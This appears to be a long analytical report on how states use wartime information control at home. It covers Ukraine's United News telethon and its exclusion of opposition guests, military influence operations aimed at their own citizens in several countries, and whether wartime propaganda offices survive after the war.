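In February 2026, Pivtorak, Krumin and colleagues counted 46 appearances on United News by people from the president's office, the government and parliament. Representatives of the authorities made 44 of them (96 percent). The other two were by a member of the small Holos party and a deputy speaker of parliament who sits as an independent. Censor.NET's *Telethon "United News"* attributes 28 of the 44 to the ruling Servant of the People party, ten to the president's office and six to the cabinet. It wrongly calls the 96 percent a share of airtime,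 when it is a share of appearances by political guests, who accounted for only about one conversation in twenty. Most of the other conversations were with soldiers, experts and local officials.

The figure also omits some officials. Two of the three most frequent guests that month, with twelve appearances each, were the spokesman of the Zaporizhzhia regional military administration and the deputy head of the Kherson one. The president appoints the heads of these administrations. Detector Media still had reason to count such guests separately, because a spokesman describing overnight shelling has a different role from a minister defending a budget.

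Kulyas made a similar count of members of parliament over two weeks in the summer of 2026. The table puts the two counts together.

| | United News | Suspilne's Pershyi |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with guests, February 2026 | 907 | 1,219 |
| Different guests, February 2026 | 503 | 692 |
| Conversations about Ukrainian politics, February 2026 | 1 | 125 |
| Appearances by members of parliament, 29 June to 12 July 2026 | 13 | 54 |
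| Of these, from the ruling party | 13 | 29 |
| Of these, from the three opposition parties | 0 | 22 |

The ruling party supplied 29 of Pershyi's 54 parliamentary guests. If United News had chosen its guests with the same odds, the chance that all thirteen of its parliamentary guests would come from the ruling party would be about one in three thousand. This calculation treats each invitation as independent, which is not quite right because programmes invite the same people repeatedly, but coincidence is still a poor explanation. The government resigned during those two weeks, and viewers who relied on United News heard no opposition politician discuss the resignation in a studio.

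European Solidarity, Poroshenko's party, hardly ever appeared on United News. The program used to invite Batkivshchyna, the party of former prime minister Yulia Tymoshenko, more often than any other opposition party. After prosecutors opened a criminal case against Tymoshenko, Batkivshchyna's politicians disappeared from the broadcast, which Pivtorak and colleagues called censorship.

That may be right, but the counts include only politicians who appeared, not those who were invited and refused. When the government resigned in July, Pershyi tried many times to get someone from the ruling party to debate two opposition members, and the ruling party declined. An opposition party might refuse because it thinks appearing on United News lends respectability to a programme it wants closed. Detector Media could settle much of this by asking each party's press office to log its invitations. Even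 so, refusals would hardly explain a month with one conversation about domestic politics, because an editor can cover politics with journalists and academics.

Some of Kulyas's findings favour the broadcast. On 6 and 7 July 2026 United News covered the front more fully than Pershyi, and he found no political promotion or Russian propaganda in it. Its newsrooms also differ from one another. When investigators searched the home of a drone manufacturer who co-owns the news site Babel, We Are Ukraine ignored the story. 1+1 broadcast his suggestion, omitted by Pershyi, that Babel's critical reporting had prompted the searches. Neither broadcaster asked why munitions that exploded after a Russian attack had been stored in the middle of Vyshneve, a town near Kyiv. In February the range of guests had also widened, after the departure of Rada, which had relied heavily on official spokespeople.

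Kulyas, who did the counting, has also criticised the broadcast, saying that the president's office keeps it "exclusively to promote its own political interests". His method has been public for years, however, and Detector Media revised it in January 2026 after comments from the participating newsrooms. Anyone with recordings of the programme can check whether the thirteen members of parliament belonged to the ruling party.

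### Viewers, trust and Brussels

Trust in United News seems to have stopped falling, at about half the 69 percent the Kyiv International Institute of Sociology found in May 2022. It was 36 percent in February 2024, and Glavcom gives 48 percent for 2023 and 37 percent for 2025. The latest figure comes from the news site of ICTV, a participating channel. Part of the fall probably had little to do with the programme, since trust in Ukrainian media as a whole also dropped below half in autumn 2024, and people in early 2022 were unusually inclined to trust anything that stood for national unity.

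The audience shrank faster, from about 40 percent of television viewing in March 2022 to roughly 10 percent by the end of 2023, according to figures the New York Times published in January 2024. Television also matters less than it did. In a 2024 survey that SCEEUS cites, 84 percent of Ukrainians got news from social media and 30 percent from television, while 73 percent used Telegram to follow events. These numbers make it hard to believe that United News keeps anyone in office, but they don't show how much it changed the minds of those who kept watching, who are presumably older and less likely to see other sources.

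The European Union, which Ukraine wants to join, has pressed for changes for two years. In October 2024 the European Commission questioned whether United News was "the best platform for enabling a free exchange of views", according to *European Commission expects Ukraine to restore broadcasters* by the Institute of Mass Information (IMI), a Ukrainian press freedom group. Mykola Tochytskyi, then the culture minister, promised to take the advice into account but said state support would end only after martial law. A year later the Commission's rating of Ukraine's readiness on freedom of expression had not changed, according to CEDEM's *Ukraine’s Progress on the Path to EU Integration* (2025).

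The European Union (2026) made this demand part of Ukraine's membership talks on 12 June 2026, when it adopted its common position on the first group of negotiating chapters. According to IMI, the EU asked Ukraine to reassess United News and gradually wind it down. IMI's account was reported by Channel 5, which has an evident interest in the matter. The EU treats this as a key indicator of whether Ukraine is building a pluralistic media system. It also praised Ukraine's work against disinformation and supported a plan for the transition to normal broadcasting.

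The government has continued to fund United News. In December 2025 funding for 2026 was uncertain because members of the ruling party had proposed moving the money elsewhere, for example to teachers' salaries, but in April 2026 the state signed contracts for the year. In October Yaroslav Yurchyshyn, a Holos politician who chairs parliament's committee on freedom of speech, proposed closing United News and using 500 million hryvnias to rebuild media that Russian attacks had damaged, according to ForUA. On 25 November TSN, the news service of 1+1, was still streaming the programme.

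### The press outside the broadcast

Ukraine's newspapers, websites and investigative teams remained separate. Most journalists chose to suspend criticism of the government when the invasion began, and Yurii Nikolov of the investigative outlet Nashi Hroshi described an "unprecedented rise in self-censorship". But investigations into corruption resumed before the end of 2022. In January 2023, Nikolov reported that the defence ministry was paying far above shop prices for soldiers' food. A deputy minister resigned within days, and the minister lost his post that September.

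Officials and others under scrutiny have fought back with several kinds of pressure:

- **Surveillance.** In January 2024 someone published secretly filmed videos of Bihus.Info's staff, and the outlet traced the operation to the SBU, Ukraine's domestic security service. Zelensky dismissed the head of the department responsible.
- **Conscription.** In April 2024 draft officers handed papers to Yevhenii Shulhat, a reporter at the investigative outlet Slidstvo.Info, in a shopping centre, shortly before it published his report on the property of a senior SBU officer's family.
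- **Lawsuits and smears.** Sukhov (2026), in *Ukrainian media face pressure as they step up scrutiny of authorities*, describes how the pressure has since moved towards the courts and to smear campaigns on social media.
- **Restricted access.** In a 2023 survey that SCEEUS cites, 51 percent of journalists complained that authorities had refused to give them information of public importance. By October 2026 Zelensky had not held a major press conference open to all media since February 2025.

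Of these, conscription is the clearest case of officials using a wartime power against a critic, though it is not a power over information. Libel suits and security service surveillance are also possible in peacetime, and Ukrainian journalists faced both, and worse, before 2022. Independent outlets also have a funding problem that Ukrainian officials did not cause. One expert estimated that about 80 percent of Ukrainian media had received money from the American aid agency USAID, whose support ended in early 2025. The state's payments to United News reached their highest level that year.

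In July 2026 a Kyiv court banned an investigative report before publication, which Ukrainian journalists could not remember a court doing before. Slidstvo.Info and the Anti-Corruption Action Centre had found that the brother of Oleksii Sukhachov, head of the State Bureau of Investigation, owned 143 apartments and other property. The order named the two organisations and one journalist but not Maksym Savchuk, a co-author, so he sent the report to other newsrooms, and 27 published it. It received four million views, far more than Savchuk thought it would have had without the ban. United News did not report the ban on the days that Kulyas analysed, although Pershyi did.

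Reporters Without Borders ranked Ukraine 55th in the world for press freedom in 2026, above the United States and up from 62nd in 2025 and 106th in 2022. A country's rank can rise because others get worse, and this ranking covers journalists' safety and finances as well as the government's behaviour. But it would be very surprising for a country to climb about fifty places while wartime controls were silencing its press. Inna Vedernikova of the newspaper Dzerkalo Tyzhnia nonetheless told Sukhov that "the space for freedom of speech is shrinking". Her view and the ranking are compatible if the press does well by world standards but is losing freedom it gained earlier.

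Two political events in 2025 are some of the best evidence that television has not protected the leadership. In July parliament passed a law removing the independence of Ukraine's two main anti-corruption bodies. Thousands protested in Kyiv and other cities, and parliament restored the bodies' independence nine days after the vote. In November Yermak resigned after anti-corruption investigators searched his home. Neither outcome would have been likely in an informational autocracy.

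### How far the broadcast has been repurposed

Government officials argue that United News serves a military purpose, because without it Russia could exploit what the presidential adviser Serhii Leshchenko called "media chaos". They also point out that the law forbids the ministry to interfere in the content, and they describe the arrangement as temporary. In 2023 Zelensky told the participating broadcasters that the programme was a friend he trusted. The channels add that it does practical good. According to 1+1's *Понад 118 млн грн для Сил оборони та підтримка соціальних кампаній* (2026), their presenters and viewers raised more than 118 million hryvnias for the armed forces in the first nine months of 2026 and supported over twenty public campaigns.

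The state created United News for the war, but only some of its uses are clearly military. Reports from the front, air raid news and appeals for donations fall within its military purpose. In the first months, a common broadcast also helped people who could not tell which of many frightening reports were true. No one has explained how excluding opposition politicians serves a military purpose. Suspilne has invited them since 2024 under the same martial law, and the government has not argued that this helped Russia. The government has also kept funding Suspilne, and the draft 2027 budget gives it 3 billion hryvnias, almost twice the amount for United News and foreign broadcasting combined.

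The arrangement shifts exposure from incumbents' rivals to incumbents. Its effect on incumbents' support is unknown, because Ukraine cannot hold elections under martial law and has had no national vote since 2019. The programme's loss of trust may even harm them. Viewers who notice that every politician in the studio belongs to one party may start to doubt the rest of the news, including what the army needs them to believe. Security officials therefore have their own reason to want the opposition back on air.

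Without the war, the channels would not have merged. Television would still have been slanted, and the government would still have applied some pressure, since Zelensky had already closed three pro-Russian channels in 2021. But rival owners used to slant the news in different directions, so viewers could find another version by changing channels. By merging the channels, the government removed most of that competition from the main terrestrial channels until Suspilne left. This loss of variety is the part of the change most fairly attributed to the war.

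On the evidence so far, United News's treatment of the opposition is a mild case of domestic repurposing. No published document shows that the president's office ordered the opposition's exclusion, and self-censorship by subsidised channels could produce the same result. The participating channels could easily weaken the charge by inviting parties in proportion to their seats in parliament and publishing each refusal.

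A harder test will come when martial law ends, because the ban on elections will end with it. Tochytskyi promised to stop supporting the broadcast at that point. If the government keeps that promise, the four channels will cover the first election campaign since the invasion with their own money, and the three excluded channels could apply to have their frequencies back. The owners of Inter and We Are Ukraine will have a strong incentive to ask for a transition period. If the state is still paying for the main television news when candidates register, the broadcast could help decide a close vote, although it has so far had little visible effect on who governs Ukraine.

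## Military influence operations and their use on the home public

The state's role in United News is public, whereas influence operations often hide their source. Armed forces have units for these operations and aim them mainly at enemies. Several have also targeted their own public, which is one form of the boomerang effect described in Coyne and Hall's *Tyranny Comes Home*.

### What an influence unit can do

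An influence unit studies an audience, writes messages for it, distributes them through channels that hide the source, and measures the results to improve the next campaign. These skills are fairly ordinary, and in July 2025 Israel's defence ministry invited universities to bid to teach them, according to +972 Magazine's *Revealed*. The ministry wanted eight courses a year with up to 40 students each. The syllabus includes marketing, dividing a population into target groups, and using intelligence both to choose messages and to check whether they worked. One course teaches information operations "in the local and international arena". The army replied that the purpose was "personal enrichment" and that the programme followed the law and the government's directives.

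Advertising agencies and election campaigns do most of this too, but a military unit can also draw on intelligence about its audience and hide its identity behind secrecy rules that keep out auditors and reporters. Its own country would be the easiest place for it to work, because its staff already know the language and the politics. The home public therefore depends for protection on legal rules and on the willingness of soldiers and officials to follow them. It is useful to know who must approve such a unit's campaigns, whether it may collect data on citizens, and whether it has to identify itself.

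### The American barrier, and what it never covered

The best-known rule separating foreign from home audiences is the American Smith-Mundt Act of 1948, which authorised the State Department to inform foreign publics about the United States. Americans could examine the material only in person, at the department's headquarters. *Apple Pie Propaganda?* (2015), a law review article, calls this a de facto ban on distribution at home, which Congress made formal in 1972. A 1985 amendment by Senator Edward Zorinsky barred the government's overseas information agency from spending money to influence American opinion. From 1990, Americans could obtain programmes more than twelve years old.

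In 2012 Congress relaxed the ban as part of the annual defence bill. The change took effect on 2 July 2013 (U.S. Department of State, 2014). Broadcasters such as Voice of America may now give their programmes to people in the United States who ask for them, according to *Facts About Smith-Mundt Modernization* by USAGM, which oversees these broadcasters. Supporters of the change cited a Minneapolis radio station that had wanted to replay Voice of America programmes to Somali Americans to counter terrorist recruiters, but could not. The *Smith-Mundt Modernization Act of 2012* kept the twelve-year wait for older programmes.

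The rule change kept the ban on trying to persuade Americans. Guidelines that USAGM (2019) issued to all its networks allow them to seek only foreign audiences and forbid them to try to influence opinion in the United States. But a broadcaster no longer breaks the rules if an American happens to hear a programme.

The 2012 amendment has nothing to do with private media, but popular accounts often misdescribe it. One Facebook post, examined by the American fact-checking site PolitiFact, claimed that President Barack Obama had made it legal for the media to lie to the public. The 1948 Act also never protected Americans from propaganda by every part of their government. When the Department of Homeland Security cleared its officers in 2019 to use fake social media profiles, some people asked whether the Act allowed it. MountainRunner's *DHS, Social Media, & the Smith-Mundt Act* (2019), a post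 on the blog of the former broadcasting governor Matt Armstrong, replied that the Act had never applied to that department. The Act did not apply to the Pentagon either, so the 2012 amendment could not have freed the army to target Americans.

Under a separate rule, Congress has forbidden the Pentagon to spend money for "publicity or propaganda purposes within the United States" unless a law specifically allows it (quoted in JURIST's *Pentagon media program did not violate propaganda rules*, 2009). The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits spending for Congress, has largely defined "propaganda" here. Its main concern is covert propaganda, in which an agency hides its role from the audience. Government departments may argue for their policies as hard as they like, as long as the audience knows the argument comes from them.

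### Britain's Information Research Department

During the Second World War, Britain's Political Warfare Executive ran propaganda into enemy and occupied Europe. The government closed it after the war, but in January 1948 Clement Attlee's Labour cabinet approved a new Foreign Office unit to counter Soviet propaganda, the Information Research Department (IRD). Christopher Mayhew, a junior minister, had proposed it to Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary. Its first head, Ralph Murray, had worked for the wartime executive. The IRD's name revealed little about its work, and part of its money came from the secret budget that also funded the intelligence services.

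The IRD's staff wrote well-researched briefings on Soviet labour camps, living standards and foreign policy for journalists, politicians and union leaders, who could use the facts as long as they did not reveal the source. Paul Lashmar and James Oliver describe this work in *Britain's Secret Propaganda War* (1998). Most of it was aimed at foreign countries, but early recipients also included Britons such as Denis Healey, who then ran the Labour Party's international department. In the 1950s the IRD supplied material to people fighting communists in British trade unions. In 1971 it sent an officer to Northern Ireland to work beside the army's information staff. In the early 1970s some of its staff also helped Edward Heath's Conservative government win support for joining the European Economic Community.

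David Owen, Labour's foreign secretary, closed the IRD in 1977, and the public learned of it from the Guardian in January 1978, thirty years after its creation. No public inquiry followed. Most of what historians know comes from files that the government began to release in the 1990s.

The IRD took people and methods from the war, but it was a new body and its purpose came from the Cold War. Its work at home clearly had political ends, but it is hard to name a party that it kept in power. Governments of both parties ran it, and the European campaign supported a policy that divided both of them. Its work in the unions helped Labour's leaders against rivals to their left, which is an advantage for incumbents but falls far short of protecting a government against the voters.

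### Retired officers on American television

In 2002, as the United States prepared to invade Iraq, the Pentagon's public affairs office began to cultivate retired officers who appeared on television as independent military experts. Victoria Clarke ran the office under Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary. Diane Farsetta, writing for a group that monitors the public relations industry, puts the number of officers at about 75. Pentagon staff arranged for them to meet senior officials, gave them talking points, helped draft their newspaper columns and commented on their performances. The Pentagon also paid for trips abroad. Many of the officers had ties to companies that wanted defence contracts, so access to the people who awarded them was valuable.

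David Barstow of the New York Times exposed the arrangement in April 2008, using internal documents that called the officers "message force multipliers". The Pentagon suspended the briefings within days. GAO's *Department of Defense--Retired Military Officers as Media Analysts*, published in July 2009, concluded that the programme had not broken the ban on propaganda. It found no evidence that the Pentagon had paid for favourable commentary or tried to conceal its contacts with the officers.

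An earlier ruling helps explain this one. In 2004 the Education Department paid the commentator Armstrong Williams to speak regularly in favour of a school reform law. GAO ruled in *Department of Education--Contract to Obtain Services of Armstrong Williams* (2005) that this was covert propaganda, because the department had not made sure that audiences knew of its role. The Pentagon gave its commentators access and information but did not pay them, which kept it within the law. Viewers would have struggled to see the difference, since in both cases a seemingly independent expert repeated a department's arguments. Farsetta made a similar objection, asking how a secretive campaign to shape opinion differs from covert propaganda.

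GAO did not examine whether the officers told viewers or networks about their ties to contractors, which it considered outside the scope of the propaganda ban. In 2011 the Pentagon's Inspector General examined whether the officers had profited from their access, but not whether they had served as mouthpieces, because GAO had already ruled on propaganda. The main legal change came in October 2009, when Congress made permanent the ban on Pentagon propaganda at home, which it had been renewing each year.

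In this case, a peacetime press office expanded its work for a new war, rather than a wartime body returning home. But a gain to incumbents is more plausible here than in most of the other cases. The officers defended the central policy of President George W. Bush's administration on national television through the 2004 election, which Bush won by about two and a half percentage points. Nobody has measured how many votes the programme changed, if any.

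### The pandemic in Canada and Britain

On 8 April 2020 the Canadian Joint Operations Command, led by Lieutenant-General Mike Rouleau, issued a plan to influence how Canadians responded to Covid-19. The army was helping care homes and remote indigenous communities at the time. The command's planners feared that lockdowns would make people anxious and irrational, and they proposed "shaping" and "exploiting" information to prevent civil disobedience. The methods resembled those that Canadian forces had used in Afghanistan, according to an Ottawa Citizen report, *Military leaders saw pandemic as unique opportunity to test propaganda techniques* (2021).

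Several senior officers questioned the ethics of the plan soon after it went out, and the command ended it on 2 May. A retired major-general, Daniel Gosselin, then investigated. The cabinet had neither requested nor approved the campaign. The commanders had believed they needed no permission, although the forces had already acknowledged that their influence doctrine was meant for adversaries. VICE's *Conspiracy Theorists Are Salivating Over a Canadian Military Psy-Op Report* quotes Gosselin describing a mindset that "permeated the thinking at many levels" of the command, rather than blaming a few keen specialists. He also thought that a lack of structured rules had contributed.

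The idea returned within months in a broader form. Boudreau (2022), in *The Rise and Fall of Military Strategic Communications at National Defence 2015-2021*, reports that the Ottawa Citizen revealed on 2 November 2020 that the military wanted a new organisation to influence Canadians. Three days later General Jonathan Vance, the chief of the defence staff, closed the group responsible. The defence minister's press secretary had already said that the government had not approved the plan and would not, according to Ceasefire.ca's *Defence Minister Sajjan cancels military plan targeting Canadians for deception operations*.

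Canada's controls on how its military collects information are still weak. In November 2026, The Canadian Press' *Spy watchdog flags privacy risk from military's online intelligence activities* (2026) reported on a review by the agency that oversees the country's intelligence work. The reviewers concluded that the military may lawfully collect public posts, but that its pandemic collection had taken in personal information about Canadians with no direct link to the operation's purpose. They found that from 2022 to 2025 the military did not consistently record which approved operation a search belonged to. It had also bought data without vetting 15 companies that specialise in information on individuals. The reviewers did not accuse the military of running new campaigns on Canadians. The weak controls matter because a unit can use audience research to prepare a home campaign without yet breaking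 any rule on influence.

Britain's case mainly concerns monitoring. The army set up the 77th Brigade in 2015, partly from its psychological operations group, to influence foreign audiences. In April 2020 General Nick Carter, the head of the armed forces, announced that its soldiers were helping the Cabinet Office to quash rumours about Covid-19. In January 2023 the campaign group Big Brother Watch published *Ministry of Truth*, which included testimony from a soldier who had served in the brigade. The soldier's orders were to look for foreign disinformation, and the brigade could not lawfully monitor people in Britain. But the soldiers treated a social media account as possibly foreign unless it stated its owner's real name and nationality, so they could read almost anyone's posts.

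The government replied that its teams had used public posts to assess trends and had not targeted individuals. The soldier described the brigade reading posts and did not claim that it ran covert messages at home. No published inquiry has tested this account. Big Brother Watch also obtained files in which civilian units had logged criticism of the government by the Conservative MP David Davis and the journalist Peter Hitchens. Ministers could benefit from such a list, though there is little sign that they used it against anyone. The government renamed the main civilian unit in 2023 but kept it running. Civilian staff were already doing the same work, so Britain would probably have monitored pandemic posts without the brigade.

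### Israel's army and its own citizens

In May 2021, during an eleven-day war with Hamas, soldiers in the Israeli army's spokesperson's unit opened fake social media accounts because they thought the public was not enthusiastic enough about the bombing of Gaza. One account, under the name Moshe Vaknin, posted 27 times in three hours on Twitter, with pictures of air strikes and a Hebrew hashtag meaning "Gaza regrets". Another, under the name Dana Lock, posted similar material on Facebook, often in groups for supporters of Benjamin Netanyahu. The soldiers also asked the owners of two popular Instagram pages to share the material. The Times of Israel's *IDF admits psychological warfare attempt targeting Israeli citizens* describes the operation, drawing on an investigation by Haaretz.

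Only six real accounts used the hashtag from the Israeli army's covert campaign, but the head of media in the army spokesman's unit gave the campaign an internal award for the best operational campaign. Israeli law forbids the army to use psychological warfare on civilians at home. After the war the spokesman, Hidai Zilberman, assured foreign journalists that his unit "doesn't engage in psychological warfare", while apologising for having wrongly told them that ground troops were entering Gaza. When Haaretz exposed the fake accounts in March 2023, the army called them an error that had lasted 24 hours. *Israeli army admits to covert influence campaign in Gaza war*, an Associated Press report by Debre, describes them as one of several deceptive tactics in that war. Nobody has shown that a minister ordered the campaign, and it didn't prevent Netanyahu from losing office the month after the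 war.

Seven months after that admission, the unit's soldiers started another covert project, "Fact Check", which posed as a non-profit news organisation on WhatsApp, YouTube and Instagram from October 2023 to December 2024. The Israeli investigative outlet The Hottest Place in Hell, which exposed it in March 2026, counted 87 Instagram posts. The posts argued that Israel was not committing genocide in Gaza and that Jews could not be colonisers in their ancestral land. Few people subscribed, but the unit recruited dozens of influencers, and the videos reached millions of viewers.

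It is doubtful that this counts as an operation against the home public. The outlet says that it aimed at Israelis as well as foreigners, but the group's description was in English and addressed students. +972 Magazine's *Inside the Israeli army's propaganda wing* also quotes a soldier who made the videos as saying that the channels "targeted foreign audiences". The case is better evidence that the unit kept hiding behind false names after an official admission of error.

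The same article describes an open form of influence that probably affects Israelis more. Sixteen military reporters belong to a "correspondents' cell" whose members get exclusive briefings, and several said critical reporters lose access. A reservist who served on the northern front in October 2023 said her unit had played down Hezbollah's attacks there to avoid panic. The morale argument for secrecy explains some of this, but not why the unit would favour friendly reporters over hostile ones.

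### South Korea's Cyber Command

South Korea's Cyber Command is the clearest example of a military unit working for a political party. South Korea has an armistice but no peace treaty with North Korea, and it created the command in 2010 with duties that included psychological warfare against the North. Between late 2011 and mid-2013, the command's psychological warfare staff posted about 9,000 comments on South Korean websites and social media that praised the government and ruling party or attacked the opposition. Park Geun-hye, the ruling party's candidate, won the December 2012 presidential election by 3.5 percentage points.

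Opposition politicians and journalists uncovered the posts in 2013. In 2014, the defence ministry's own investigators blamed the unit's commanders and cleared the minister, Kim Kwan-jin. Prosecutors investigated again only after parliament had impeached Park and the opposition had won the presidency in 2017. A court convicted Kim of political interference in 2019, and after appeals he received a two-year sentence in 2023. President Yoon Suk-yeol pardoned him in 2024. The civilian intelligence service had run a similar campaign, and its former chief, Won Sei-hoon, also went to prison.

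The posts are unlikely to have decided the result, since nine thousand comments over a year and a half is a very small share of what South Koreans write online, and Park won by more than a million votes. Still, the motive is clear, and the unit used a tool meant for the enemy on South Korean voters.

### How the cases compare

| Case | Wartime tool? | Outside the military purpose? | Gain to incumbents? | Without the war? |
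|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRD at home, 1948–1977 | Staff and methods only | Yes | Some, under both parties | Probable, because of the Cold War |
| Pentagon analysts, 2002–2008 | No, a press office | Largely | Plausible, unmeasured | Unlikely |
| Canadian plan, 2020 | Methods from Afghanistan | Yes | None visible | Unlikely in that form |
| 77th Brigade, 2020 | Yes | Largely | Slight | Probable, through civilian units |
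| Israeli fake accounts, 2021 | Yes | Yes, to raise support | Mainly the army | Unlikely |
| "Fact Check", 2023–2024 | Yes | Partly, mostly aimed abroad | Little | Unlikely |
| South Korean posts, 2011–2013 | Yes | Yes | Intended, probably small | Uncertain |

The table supports a modest version of the repurposing step. Armed forces use influence methods on their own citizens, even where the law or their own doctrine forbids it. Officers and officials who thought they were helping often started these operations, as in Canada and Israel, and the institution's reputation was at stake more often than a politician's career. There is no good evidence that any of these operations kept a government in office.

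The methods also differ greatly in reach. Fake accounts mostly failed to attract attention. The Pentagon and the IRD reached far larger audiences by supplying material to people the public already trusted, such as newspaper writers and retired generals, and "Fact Check" gained its millions of viewers through influencers. A ruler who wanted to use wartime methods for political ends would do better to work through trusted figures and influencers than through fake accounts, and a law that bans only paid or disguised messages would catch few of these operations.

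### The operations nobody has exposed

The table includes only operations that became public, which may be an unrepresentative sample. The public learned about the IRD after thirty years, the Pentagon's programme after six and the Israeli accounts after about two. If an army started a programme in 2023 and hid it as well as the IRD was hidden, it would come to light around 2053. The recent cases are therefore the ones that surfaced quickly, usually because they were clumsy or someone inside objected.

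Nobody knows what share of such operations is eventually exposed. Seven known cases would imply about fourteen operations in total if half are exposed, and about seventy if one in ten is.

It is harder to say whether the hidden cases are worse than the known ones. South Korea's case suggests they could be, because the people who gained from the operation controlled the first investigation, and prosecutors reached the minister only after his side had lost power. A campaign that kept its sponsors in office might never be investigated. Officials can also delay bad news without conspiring. In Canada, the Office of the Public Sector Integrity Commissioner's *Case Report* (2023) found repeated delays in publishing findings of wrongdoing at the defence department.

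Partisan influence operations give insiders who support the other party a reason to leak. Large operations also have many witnesses, so it is hard to reach millions of people for years in secret. The exception is an operation that relies on intermediaries with their own reasons to keep quiet, such as the IRD's journalists, who did so for decades. Using software to write and post the messages would also reduce the number of soldiers who could talk to a reporter.

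Press exposure can also exaggerate military influence operations. Newspapers have a stronger story when a foreign campaign seems to target the home public, and a plan that officers stopped within a month can look like a finished operation. In Canada, the populist politician Maxime Bernier took the 2020 plan as proof that the military had "targeted us with psy-ops".

Historians could use declassified archives to estimate the share of domestic influence operations that the press missed. They could draw a random sample of the IRD's files on work inside Britain and check how many of the activities in them had reached the press before the government released the files. The estimate would cover only one department in one period, and it would miss any files that officials destroyed or still withhold. But it would give a measured exposure rate in place of a guess, and other countries could do the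 same as their own files open.

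## Which wartime information bodies survive the war

The main wartime information offices of the twentieth century were public bodies with founding orders, budgets and closing dates, so survival, the second step of the route, is much easier to check than repurposing. Armies, however, can hide a small influence unit for decades. Most of the famous American and British offices closed within a year of the end of the fighting, but some laws, careers and business arrangements from the same wars lasted for generations.

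### Two theories of what a war leaves behind

Robert Higgs, an American economic historian, set out the ratchet effect in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987). In a war or a depression, the public demands action, and government grows in scale (its spending and staff) and in scope (the matters it has authority over). Officials tend to prefer controls to taxes because controls hide what a policy costs. After the crisis, government shrinks only partway.

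Suppose C₀ is a state's capacity before the war, Cw its wartime peak and C₁ the level at which it settles afterwards. The share of the wartime growth that survives is then

r = (C₁ − C₀) / (Cw − C₀)

The ratchet effect implies an r between 0 and 1. An r of 0 means the state has given back all the capacity it gained during the war, and a negative r means it has less than it had before the war. For information control, capacity could mean staff, legal powers or the share of news that officials handle, so r can be zero on one measure and high on another.

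Wartime powers tend to persist in statutes, court rulings and administrative decisions, according to Econlib, an online library of economics. New York City's rent controls, for example, date from the Second World War. Ideology also changes, and people who once opposed a larger government may come to accept it. Higgs did not think a crisis was enough by itself to expand government, and the F. A. Hayek Program, a research centre sympathetic to his work, stresses the role he gave to ideology during and after an emergency. Critics reply that his own ideology shapes his account and that he neglects other explanations for the growth of government.

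Coyne and Hall's boomerang effect concerns methods that a state develops abroad, where its constitution protects few of the people it controls. They originally described four channels that bring the methods home:

1. Centralisation: intervening abroad moves decisions and power to the national government.
2. Human capital: soldiers and officials learn to monitor, censor and suppress, and come to think of it as normal.
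3. Administrative dynamics: those people take jobs in home agencies or private firms and change how these work.
4. Physical capital: equipment built for use on foreigners makes control at home cheaper and harder to notice.

Coyne and Hall's later book leaves centralisation off the list of channels.

Their main example is Ralph Van Deman, an American army officer. In the Philippines after 1898, he compiled files on the finances, families and politics of leading Filipinos. When he came home in 1902, the army showed little interest in his skills. He lobbied for years, and in May 1917, a month after the United States entered the First World War, the army created a military intelligence section under him, with a branch for news censorship. The section worked with private volunteers who investigated suspected radicals and German sympathisers. In 1919 the war secretary called for an end to using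 private citizens as spies, and in 1929 the secretary of state closed the associated code-breaking office. The army set up a new one the next year, and today's National Security Agency descends from it.

Van Deman's fifteen-year wait suggests that skills learned abroad go unused at home until a new emergency creates demand for them. Coyne and Hall accept that courts and voters can block the process and that visibly brutal methods are rarely brought home. They claim that the changes are hard to reverse, not that they are permanent. These qualifications are sensible, but they make the theory hard to refute, because the effect may take decades to appear and may later disappear.

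### American and British offices that closed

President Woodrow Wilson created the Committee on Public Information on 13 April 1917 and put the journalist George Creel in charge. It published a daily bulletin, made films and posters, and recruited 75,000 volunteers to give four-minute talks on subjects such as the draft and war bonds, mostly in cinemas while the projectionist changed reels. Creel counted over 300 million listeners in a country of 103 million people, which would be about three talks per person.

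Creel at first drew on an emergency fund that Wilson could spend as he liked, so Congress had little control over the committee. In 1918 he had to ask Congress for money and got much less than he wanted, partly because he had insulted its members. That November, six days before the armistice, Wilson's Democrats lost both houses despite the largest propaganda campaign the country had ever seen, though the campaign was about the war, not the party. Creel stopped the domestic work after the armistice. Congress ended the committee on 30 June 1919, and Creel later complained that this left nobody with the authority to sign a cheque. Wilson issued the order abolishing it on 21 August.

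The value of r was zero when measured by staff, and may have been negative when measured by public tolerance for propaganda. In the 1920s and 1930s, many Americans came to believe that propaganda had tricked them into the First World War. President Franklin Roosevelt did not create a comparable body, the Office of War Information, until June 1942, six months after Pearl Harbor.

The Office of War Information, led by the radio commentator Elmer Davis, had a domestic branch and an overseas branch. After the Republicans gained seats in the 1942 midterm elections, they and conservative Southern Democrats attacked the domestic branch as a publicity office for Roosevelt. Their evidence included a magazine for foreign readers with a flattering profile of him. In 1943, two years before the war ended, Congress cut the domestic branch's budget so far that it gave up most of its own pamphlets and films.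 President Harry Truman closed the whole office in September 1945, around the time the Office of Censorship closed.

Truman moved the overseas work, including the Voice of America radio station, to the State Department. The boomerang effect would make this the branch to worry about, since its staff had practised on foreigners, but for decades the Smith-Mundt Act and its amendments largely kept their output away from Americans. One reason for the rule was fear of government propaganda, and another was that American news companies did not want to compete with the state.

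Britain divided information control among several bodies in the First World War. The Press Bureau, which opened in August 1914, issued official news and told editors what to leave out. A secret bureau at Wellington House in London supplied books and pamphlets to readers abroad. In 1918 the prime minister, David Lloyd George, put much of the propaganda under a Ministry of Information led by Lord Beaverbrook, who owned the Daily Express. Members of parliament objected to a newspaper owner holding the post. The ministry closed around the end of 1918 and the Press Bureau in April 1919. Lloyd George's coalition won a landslide in December 1918, so no hostile majority forced him to close them.

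Governments can revive an abolished information body more easily than it may seem. Britain abolished its first Ministry of Information after the First World War, but officials began planning a new one in 1935, and it opened the day after Britain declared war in 1939. After the Second World War, Clement Attlee's government replaced it with the Central Office of Information, which made public information films on subjects such as road safety until 2012. This wartime propaganda ministry therefore left a lasting successor, which governments of both main parties used mostly for routine but useful work.

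### Laws and careers that outlasted the offices

The Espionage Act of June 1917 has outlasted every American propaganda office of its time. Congress widened it in May 1918 with the Sedition Act, which made it a crime to use disloyal or abusive language about the government or the armed forces. Eugene Debs, the Socialist Party's leader, was sentenced to ten years for an anti-war speech and ran for president from prison in 1920. Congress repealed the Sedition Act soon after that election but kept the Espionage Act.

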